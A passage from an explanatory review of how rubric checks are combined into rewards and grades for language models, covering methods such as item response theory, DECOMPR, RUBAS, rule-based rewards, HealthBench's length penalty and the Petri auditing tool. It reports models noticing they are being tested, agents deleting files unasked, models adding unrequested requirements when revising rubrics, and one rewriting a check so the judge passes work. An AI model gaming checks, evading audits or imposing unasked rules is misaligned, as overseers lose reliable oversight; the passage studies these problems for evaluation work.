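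Focal Reward doesn't distinguish hard checks from faulty ones. Asgari and colleagues found a check that wrongly failed more than half of the good answers. A model can't learn to pass a check like that reliably by doing good work, so Focal Reward would keep giving the check extra weight. It can also give too little weight to safety checks. If agents ask before deleting files 95% of the time, the check on asking has almost no weight, and the few violations barely lower the reward until they become common.

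### One quality behind all the answers

Exam designers have long used item response theory to estimate ability from a pattern of right and wrong answers. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat an answer as the candidate and the checks as exam questions. An answer of quality $z$ passes check $k$ with probability

$$\Pr(\text{pass}) = \Phi\big(a_k(z-b_k)\big)$$

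where $b_k$ is the difficulty of the check, $a_k$ is how sharply it separates good answers from poor ones, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains the whole pattern of passes and failures, given a starting assumption that most answers are near 0.

Suppose two checks have equal points and a difficulty of 0. The first, whether the tests pass, separates good reports from poor ones sharply ($a = 2$), while the second, whether the report opens with a summary, hardly separates them ($a = 0.5$). With a standard normal prior, a report that passes only the test check gets a reward of 0.36, and one that passes only the summary check gets −0.36. A sum would give both reports 0.5.

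A small network predicts $a_k$ and $b_k$ from the wording of the request and the check, and keeps adjusting to the judge's latest answers. With Qwen3.5-4B, training raised the share of checks passed across four datasets from 71.0% to 73.4% with the weighted sum and to 75.1% with the item-response reward. The item-response reward's 1.7-point lead disappeared on two other models, where the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each condition had only one training run, so some of the lead may be due to chance.

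More encouragingly, typical answers were 11% to 48% shorter after training with this formula than after training on the sum, depending on the model. The formula also makes it possible to run only the checks that would reveal most about the current answers. A model trained this way with half of the checks scored within 0.1 points of one trained on the sum with all of them, and each training step on medical and science prompts took about a quarter less time.

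The main risk is in how the formula defines quality. Because it has no outcomes or human labels, it defines quality as whatever makes an answer pass many checks at once. With rubrics that mostly reward adding content, like those Mahmoud and colleagues studied, the estimate would probably mostly measure thoroughness. A check against padding would then look uninformative and count for little, because thorough answers tend to fail it. The same might happen to a check on a rare but disastrous action. Yazdani and colleagues acknowledge that rubrics with real trade-offs may require estimating more than one quality.

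The formula also does not protect against a judge's bias towards long answers. When the researchers simulated a judge that was too lenient with them, a plain count of passed checks gave slightly more accurate rewards than the formula did.

### Weights taken from the request

After finding that a judge's weights for travellers drifted with the wording of a plan, Zheng and colleagues designed a reward, DECOMPR, that sets the weights from the request alone. A script gives each traveller a difficulty score $d_i$ based on their requirements, and converts the scores into weights:

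$$w_i = \frac{e^{d_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{d_j/\tau}}$$

A smaller $\tau$ gives more of the weight to the traveller who is hardest to please. In the paper's example, each hard requirement adds 1 to a traveller's difficulty, each soft preference adds 0.5, and $\tau$ is 2. Three travellers with difficulties of 5, 1 and 3 get weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. If a plan satisfies them at 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80, it scores 0.72 with equal weights but 0.55 with these, because the traveller with the largest weight is the least satisfied.

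They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 6,000 requests and tested it on 650 others:

| Reward | Group utility | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 6.17 | 48.1 |
| Checklist | 6.28 | 46.2 |
| Fixed-weight rubric | 6.31 | 46.6 |
| Holistic rating | 6.50 | 46.4 |
| DECOMPR | 7.07 | 49.8 |

The holistic rating beat both ordinary formulas on utility, and DECOMPR beat the holistic rating. DECOMPR was also the only reward that didn't make the plans less fair. But its fixed weights may not be the reason, because DECOMPR also changes how the observations are made. It assesses each traveller separately and relies mostly on tools and programs to check facts and requirements. A training run with the same assessments and equal weights would have isolated the effect of the weights, but Zheng and colleagues didn't include one.

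Fixing the weights in advance prevents the model from influencing them, but the people who write the requests still can. In the three-traveller example, adding one hard requirement multiplies a traveller's weight relative to everyone else's by about 1.65. With the larger $\tau$ used in training, the factor would be about 1.22.

### Safety conditions inside a sum

Some actions should fail a case no matter how good the rest is. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a reward with four parts: safe use of tools, safe inputs to those tools, a safe final response, and helpfulness. Each part is scored from −1 to 1, and the total is a weighted sum of the scores. The rubric can mark a check as non-negotiable, but failing it penalises only the part it belongs to. Only failing to finish within the length limit overrides the total, replacing it with a fixed −0.5.

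Helpfulness can still make up for a serious violation. For requests that Loye and colleagues class as sensitive, the four weights are 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 2.5. If a forbidden tool call sets the first part to −1 and the other parts are perfect, the agent still earns 3.5 out of 8.5, or 0.41. An agent that passes every safety check but gives no help earns the same score.

Training with RUBAS still lowered risk the most. On four tests of agent safety, Qwen3-8B's average risk score was 52.7 before training, 26.0 after training on a single safe-or-unsafe verdict from a guard model, and 15.9 after training with RUBAS. It called functions about as correctly after either kind of training. With Qwen3-14B the gap was smaller, at 27.7 for the single verdict and 24.8 for RUBAS. In one example, when a user asked for "unnecessary files" to be cleared, most of the other trained agents deleted files, while the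 RUBAS agent asked first.

It's hard to credit the formula for this, because RUBAS also records far more than a guard model's one-word verdict. Programs answer every check except whether the agent refused, and each rubric is tailored to its scenario. The main ablations remove whole parts of the reward rather than the non-negotiable conditions, so the effect of those conditions is unknown.

Stricter rules did worse than the plain sum in two of the other studies, as the rows for the hard gate and the veto show. But those tests measured average quality, which barely reflects rare disasters, so a true override for a few dangerous actions may still be worth a drop in average quality.

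### What the formulas need

The formulas differ in how much somebody has to know beforehand and in how easily an auditor can check a score:

| Formula | What it needs in advance | What an auditor needs to recompute a score |
|---|---|---|
| GEAR | Which checks depend on which | Check scores, weights and the graph |
| Clipping | Only the rubric | Scores of all the answers to the same prompt |
| Focal Reward | Starting weights | Scores of all the answers to the same prompt |
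| Item response | Checks that all measure one quality | Check results and the network's current estimates |
| DECOMPR | Each person's requirements and how to count them | The request and each person's satisfaction score |
| RUBAS | Whether a request is harmful, sensitive or benign | The log, the rubric and the weights for that type of request |

DECOMPR and RUBAS are the easiest to follow, because their weights don't depend on the answers. With clipping and Focal Reward, the same answer can get a different score depending on which other answers are scored with it. That doesn't matter much in training, which compares answers to the same prompt, but it rules out a fixed pass mark for accepting an agent's work. The item-response score is the hardest to explain, because the effect of one failed check depends on the other results and on a network that keeps changing.

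Even a readable formula can leave much of the combining to the judge. DECOMPR fixes how much each traveller counts, but when a program can't check a traveller's preferences, a language model still decides how well the plan serves that traveller overall.

None of the formulas can penalise something that no check covers, as Lv and colleagues acknowledge for GEAR. A holistic judge might, but only two studies, by Zheng and colleagues and by Loye and colleagues, trained a model on an overall verdict for comparison. In both, the formula won, but it also used better observations. Adding a rubric-guided holistic rating to the GEAR experiment, with the same judge and rubrics, would show whether the repaired formula can match the holistic rating.

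## Graders in use and how their rubrics change

Anyone who runs a grader for months also has to validate it and keep its rubric up to date. Four graders whose builders or maintainers have described them show how differently developers divide the work between model and formula. This table lists them by how much the formula decides, starting with the most:

| Grader | Who writes the checks | What the model decides | What the formula decides |
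|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rule-based rewards, for safety training | Researchers, from a written policy | How likely each statement about an answer is to be true | Most of what the reward says about safety |
| HealthBench, a medical test | Physicians, for each conversation | Whether the answer meets each check | The score |
| Petri, a tool for auditing behavior | Its developers or users | A score from 1 to 10 for each kind of behavior | Only the average over repeated runs |
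| RAND's autograder | The experts behind each test | The whole grade | Nothing |

### Rule-based rewards at OpenAI

OpenAI's method is no longer current, but its builders documented it in unusual detail. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted a chatbot to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Training data for this usually came from human raters, who filled gaps in their instructions with their own preferences. In one experiment, some raters favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries.

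The researchers started from a policy that assigns each kind of request a firm refusal, a gentle refusal or full help. They broke the policy into yes-or-no statements, for example that the answer contains a short apology or criticises the user. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and a formula turns the probabilities into a reward:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

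Here $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from a reward model trained on people's preferences for helpful answers, $\phi_i$ is a cue and $w_i$ is its weight. Meijer and colleagues would call this mechanical synthesis, with the reward model's score as the overall judgment.

Some of the cues combine several statements. For instance, a program multiplies the probabilities of all the statements that make up an ideal refusal and uses the product as another cue. An apology can then add more to the sum when it comes with a clear refusal and no lecture.

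To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with forbidden content. The policy determines how the four rank, and a fitting procedure finds weights that put their total rewards in the same order. The data used to fit the weights therefore reflect only what the policy's writers wanted. Because no later outcome was involved, the weights aren't proper in Dawes's sense.

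Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand, from 1 for an ideal answer to −1 for forbidden content. These models generally refused more harmless requests than models trained with fitted weights, though they could be safer. Multiplying all the hand-set weights by ten also changed the results, because the checks are combined with the reward model's score and the size of their weights affects how much they count. It would make no difference in a checklist used alone.

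The researchers labelled 518 answers themselves to validate the model that judges the statements. Its average accuracy was 43.8% for the smallest model they tried and 93.6% for the largest. They had tuned the judge's prompts on these labels, so the second figure may be a little flattering. They then had people who didn't know which model was which assess the trained chatbots:

| Training data or reward | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
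|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

This is good evidence that the method works, but it only weakly supports formulas over overall verdicts. The human ratings trained a reward model, which then trained the chatbot, while the rules went straight into the reward. The relevant comparison would have been a language model that read the whole policy and gave one rating. Mu and colleagues say that models are more accurate on narrow statements than on ratings against a long policy, but they report this as an observation, not an experimental result.

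Their account of fixing mistakes is more persuasive. The first chatbot they trained on human ratings refused every harmless request in their test because too few of the examples showed a refusal getting a low rank. They discovered this only after training and had to add bad refusals to the data by hand. An edited rule, by contrast, applies immediately to every answer the judge sees. The Decoder reports that rule-based rewards had been part of OpenAI's safety systems since GPT-4, although the policy in the published experiments was a simplified example.

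### HealthBench and the cost of length

HealthBench is a medical test that several training experiments used. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 checks for 5,000 conversations, typically about 11 for each. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that checks can carry positive or negative points, so an answer can lose credit for a harmful statement. GPT-4.1 decides which checks an answer meets, and the builders later validated its grading against physicians.

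Physicians don't always agree with one another about these checks, and in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* DeepSeek matched their judgments almost as well as the average physician did. But agreement on single checks covers only what a judge observes, not how the observations are combined. Even if a judge decided every check as a physician would, the total points could still rank the answers in an order the physician would reject.

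HealthBench's successor corrects for one way that can happen. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes HealthBench Professional as 525 cases in which a model answers a clinician's question, again with rubrics from physicians. Because long answers tend to satisfy more checks, the test adjusts each score for length. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula:

$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000)$$

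where $s$ is the score as a fraction, $\ell$ is the answer's length in characters, and $c$ is $2.94 \times 10^{-5}$. Every 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000 cost 2.9 points out of 100. The same report applies the formula to HealthBench Hard with a larger constant, $7.84 \times 10^{-5}$, so there they cost 7.8 points.

The adjustment can reverse a ranking. On HealthBench Hard, the medical model KMed-31B has an adjusted score of 25.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol has 41.2. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6-sol's about 1,700, so their scores before the adjustment were about 41.7 and 38.9. The adjustment turned KMed-31B's lead of nearly three points into a deficit of about 16, and the size of that deficit depends on the constant chosen for the adjustment.

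A fixed penalty per character also treats needless and essential paragraphs alike. If a check is worth 5% of the points, a 150-character sentence that satisfies it on HealthBench Professional gains 5 points and loses 0.4, so a model can still raise its score by mentioning one more item in passing. Taken literally, the formula gives a blank answer 5.9 points on HealthBench Professional and 15.7 on HealthBench Hard because it is short. A judge giving an overall verdict could tell useful length from padding, though when comparing science answers, DeepSeek often excused padding because an answer was complete.

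### Petri's judge

Petri tests how a model behaves over a long conversation. Anthropic built it and later handed it to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the handover and the release of version 3.0 took place in May 2026, and that Anthropic has used the tool to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes an audit that uses three models. An auditor takes one of more than 170 short scenario descriptions and acts it out with the target, the model under test, for up to 30 turns, inventing the user and the tools as it goes. A judge then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, such as unprompted flattery or awareness of being tested. It justifies each score above 1 by citing specific messages, which a person can look up.

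No formula combines the 38 scores. For an overall result, users can turn to a dimension called "concerning", which the judge also scores directly. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used it to compare ways of filtering training data, with GPT-5.5 as both auditor and judge. The averages for the different versions of the target ranged only from 2.82 to 3.04, over 1,500 conversations each. Users can't tell from the overall rating which behavior produced such a difference. The other scores might help, but no rule links them to the overall rating. Feuer and colleagues' regression would be an easy way to find out how closely the judge's overall rating follows its other scores.

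Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* advises users to rely on differences between runs more than on absolute scores, because the judge isn't perfectly calibrated. It also advises them to rerun both sides of the comparison if they reword a dimension, and to look first at the scores for the audit itself. If the auditor never set up a coherent scenario, or the target noticed the test, the target's other scores may mean very little.

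Much of Petri's development in 2026 has addressed that last problem. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make targets less likely to notice the test. Anthropic says version 3.0 introduced an add-on that can run the target with its real system prompt and surrounding software. These changes improve what the judge observes, and would be just as useful if the judge's scores went into a formula.

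### A comparison on the same cases

Accounts like these show that a design is feasible and describe choices that a table of results would leave out, such as the size of the length penalty. They are much less useful for choosing between designs, because builders mostly describe the one they adopted. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, did compare several designs, using four sets of work that experts had already graded.

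In the simplest design, a judge reads the whole rubric and gives one grade. In a second, the judge answers yes or no to each item on a list, one at a time, and a program counts the yeses. In a third, a language model splits the rubric into a tree of smaller criteria, and an optimizer finds weights for them using 85 artificial examples. Dev and colleagues used the list for tests with well-defined items and the tree for more subjective ones.

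The table gives the average error as a fraction of the grading scale. The first number in each cell is for the single grade and the second is for the tree or list:

| Judge | Student essays (tree) | Harmful requests (tree) | Biology answers (list) | DNA-ordering tasks (list) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | .134 / .136 | .098 / .235 | .120 / .144 | .038 / .086 |
| GPT-4o | .119 / .155 | .105 / .196 | .131 / .146 | .045 / .076 |
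| GPT-4.1 mini | .128 / .142 | .114 / .218 | .152 / .136 | .041 / .086 |
| GPT-4o mini | .129 / .167 | .146 / .251 | .175 / .148 | .105 / .131 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | .136 / .180 | .133 / .387 | .263 / .155 | .060 / .081 |

The single grade had the smaller error in 17 of the 20 comparisons. All three exceptions involved smaller models grading biology answers. Dev and colleagues suggest that such models have trouble handling many criteria at once. They recommend the single grade as the default.

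That seems a fair recommendation for these tests, but the tree results are weak evidence about formulas in general. A model had invented the criteria, and the weights came from artificial examples that other models had written and graded. Dev and colleagues suspect that the tree fitted those examples too closely. The essay experts had also graded on a holistic scale, so a judge that grades the same way has an advantage in matching them.

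The lists are a better test because they use the experts' own items. They did worse in all five DNA comparisons, but there were only 70 DNA cases and 48 biology answers. The judges are also old now. The report's headline result, an error 9 to 25 percentage points lower, comes from comparing the single grade with weaker baseline judges, not with the tree or the list.

### When a model reviews its own rubric

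Rubrics need revising when policies change or new kinds of failure appear, and the cheapest way to revise them is to ask a language model. Asgari and colleagues tested this on 108 security reports like those in their strictness experiments. Of these, 36 were correct, and 12 of the flawed ones left out a real weakness that the rubric's author hadn't known about.

There were two starting rubrics. The hand-written one passed 97.2% of the correct reports but caught none of the 12 unexpected omissions. Opus drafted the other, which was too strict, and revised it after seeing 36 reports labelled pass or fail. Revising it with those labels raised the share of correct reports passed from 5.6% to more than 80%. The labels also led Opus to add an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness, and with that question the rubric caught all 12 omissions.

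Claude models then reviewed both rubrics for four rounds. They saw no labels, just a general instruction to look for ambiguity, gaps and flaws that no check would catch. The table shows the main damage to each rubric:

| Reviser | Hand-written rubric: correct reports passed | Label-taught rubric: unexpected omissions caught |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting rubric) | 97.2% | 100% |
| Opus, two runs | 5.6% and 11.1% | 25.0% and 8.3% |
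| Sonnet | 63.9% | 25.0% |
| Haiku | 5.6% | 66.7% |
| Opus, keeping the number of checks fixed | 72.2% | 16.7% |
| Opus, only deleting or merging checks | 100% | 100% |

The hand-written rubric became too strict because the revisers added requirements of their own, especially that a report should recommend a fix. In one environment, Opus's final version had nine checks, three of which failed every correct report. Those three required a recommended fix, a mention of missing logs on a second account, and a mention of some minor gap in protection. A thoughtful reviewer might suggest any of these additions, but none was part of the task.

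The label-taught rubric lost its open question in three ways. Opus mostly deleted it, calling it vague in one note. Sonnet replaced it with a closed list of expected items, which can't catch an omission that isn't on the list. In several environments, Haiku wrote into the question that there were no further weaknesses, so the judge should normally answer yes.

Tests written by a model didn't reveal the problem either. Before these experiments, Asgari and colleagues had tried to repair the over-strict draft by having a model write test reports along with the verdicts they should get. The judge agreed with at least 71 of the 72 intended verdicts in every round, but 94% of the real correct reports still failed under the rubric. The model had written its good examples to its own standard and included recommended fixes in them.

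The same drift occurred with human labels. One round of review cut the share of good RAGTruth responses that passed from 71.4% to 46.4%, and the share of good SummEdits summaries from 78.4% to 54.9%. When the review could only delete or merge checks, the share changed little on RAGTruth but still fell by about eight points on SummEdits, where merging had produced longer, more demanding checks.

### Sharing out the credit for a failure

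To see which checks a reviser should leave alone, Asgari and colleagues calculated how much each contributed to the verdicts. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. Imagine adding a rubric's checks one at a time in random order. Under an all-must-pass rule, the verdict changes from pass to fail when the first unsatisfied check arrives, and each unsatisfied check is equally likely to be first. So if $F$ is the set of checks that a piece of work fails, the share of check $j$ is

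$$\phi_j = \begin{cases} 1/|F| & \text{if } j \text{ is in } F \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A share counts as credit if the work really was flawed and as blame if it was correct. Here is their worked example, with checks for a coding agent's report put in place of their letters:

| Report | True label | Checks failed | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flawed | Permission | Permission 1 |
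| 2 | Flawed | Permission, tests | 1/2 each |
| 3 | Flawed | Tests, unfinished work, summary | 1/3 each |
| 4 | Correct | Summary | Summary 1 |
| 5 | Correct | None | None |

The permission check has 1.5 credits, the tests check 0.83, and the other two 0.33 each. The summary check also has 1 unit of blame. Deleting the permission check would let report 1 pass, because no other check catches it. Deleting the summary check would let the correct report 4 pass, and report 3 would still be caught by two other checks.

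The credits depend on the other checks in the rubric, so a developer has to recalculate them after each change. The developer could remove either the tests check or the unfinished-work check without affecting any verdict, but if both were removed, only the summary check would catch report 3. The equal shares also depend on the all-must-pass rule. A weighted sum with a pass mark makes the calculation harder, because one failed check may not change the verdict by itself but may change it when another check also fails.

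Applying the method to the revised rubrics for the security reports showed that self-review had removed the wrong checks. Of the 186 checks the revisers deleted, 78 had each caught a flawed report that no other check caught, and only two had contributed to failing a correct one.

### Controlling the changes

Programmers often require a change to pass tests before it goes into a shared program. Asgari and colleagues tried four similar restrictions on rubric changes: a test on labelled reports, a freeze on checks that came from people or labels, a rule based on the credits, and a combination of the freeze and the credit rule.

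| Gate | What it allows | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled test | A whole revision, if verdicts on a labelled sample barely get worse | One revision passed the gate but cut correct reports passed elsewhere from 95.8% to 70.8% |
| Freeze | New checks that fail no more than half of all reports; no edits to frozen checks | Correct reports passed fell to 83.3% in one case |
| Credit rule | Deletions that lose no unique catch; additions that carry no blame | Unexpected omissions caught fell to between 25% and 50% |
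| Freeze and credit rule | Changes that satisfy both | Correct reports passed fell from 75.0% to 58.3% in one case |

The credit rule failed because each environment had only one report with an unexpected omission. When the researchers scored that report, they withheld its label from the gate so that the label couldn't influence the report's verdict. Without that label, the open question appeared to catch nothing that other checks missed, so the gate let revisers delete the question. A check against a rare kind of sabotage would have the same problem, since there may be no recorded case to show that it works. The freeze protects such a check because of where it came from, regardless of its record.

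Together, the freeze and the credit rule kept nine of ten series of revisions within five points of their starting quality. They restored the RAGTruth rubric but recovered only about half of the loss on SummEdits. Much of what the SummEdits rubric had gained from the labels was in clauses within longer checks, and the freeze protected only some of those clauses.

Preserving a rubric also preserves its blind spots. In the regraded series for the hand-written rubric, the rubric still caught none of the 12 unexpected omissions with this combined gate. The ungated revisions had caught most of them, but only by failing nearly everything. The real improvement had come from the 36 labelled reports, which showed the reviser which of its assumptions were wrong.

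### When the judge model changes

When a developer replaces the judge model, a formula's checks and weights stay the same, but the judge's answers may change. Asgari and colleagues regraded six versions of their rubrics with Haiku and Opus in place of Sonnet. The new judges gave the same answers as Sonnet on 97% to 98% of 4,806 checks. All three are Claude models, so switching to another company's model could well change more answers. The accuracy of OpenAI's statement judge ranged from 43.8% to 93.6% depending on the size of the model, so a careless replacement could make grading much less accurate.

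Separate answers let a developer find out what changed. After rerunning a few hundred labelled cases, they might see that the new model is stricter about apologies, for example, and reword that one check. They may also need to refit any fitted weights, which suit the old model's probabilities. The formula has more parts to maintain, but the developer can test each part by itself.

An overall verdict has fewer parts, and if there is no written rubric, revisers can't add extra requirements to it. But its standard can change even if nobody edits the wording. On Asgari and colleagues' general scales from 1 to 5, for example, the share of correct reports that passed depended heavily on the judge. A developer who swapped judges would notice the change in the pass rate but couldn't tell from the ratings why it happened.

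Meridian Labs lets Petri's users measure such a shift by having a new judge rescore old transcripts without rerunning the audit. The old and new results are comparable if the new judge will score the same material. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) asked two models to rate the auditor's behavior in 893 transcripts. Claude Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of them, mostly about cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while GPT-5.6 Sol declined nine. The researchers averaged the two ratings when they had both and otherwise used the one they had, so the result on some of the most dangerous topics depended on how lenient a single judge was.

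A panel of judges, like the three that scored each transcript in *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), can reduce the effect of replacing one of them, but it can't show which standard is right. Checking that requires testing both designs on labelled cases that nobody used to write the rubric or tune the judge, including a few examples of each rare failure.
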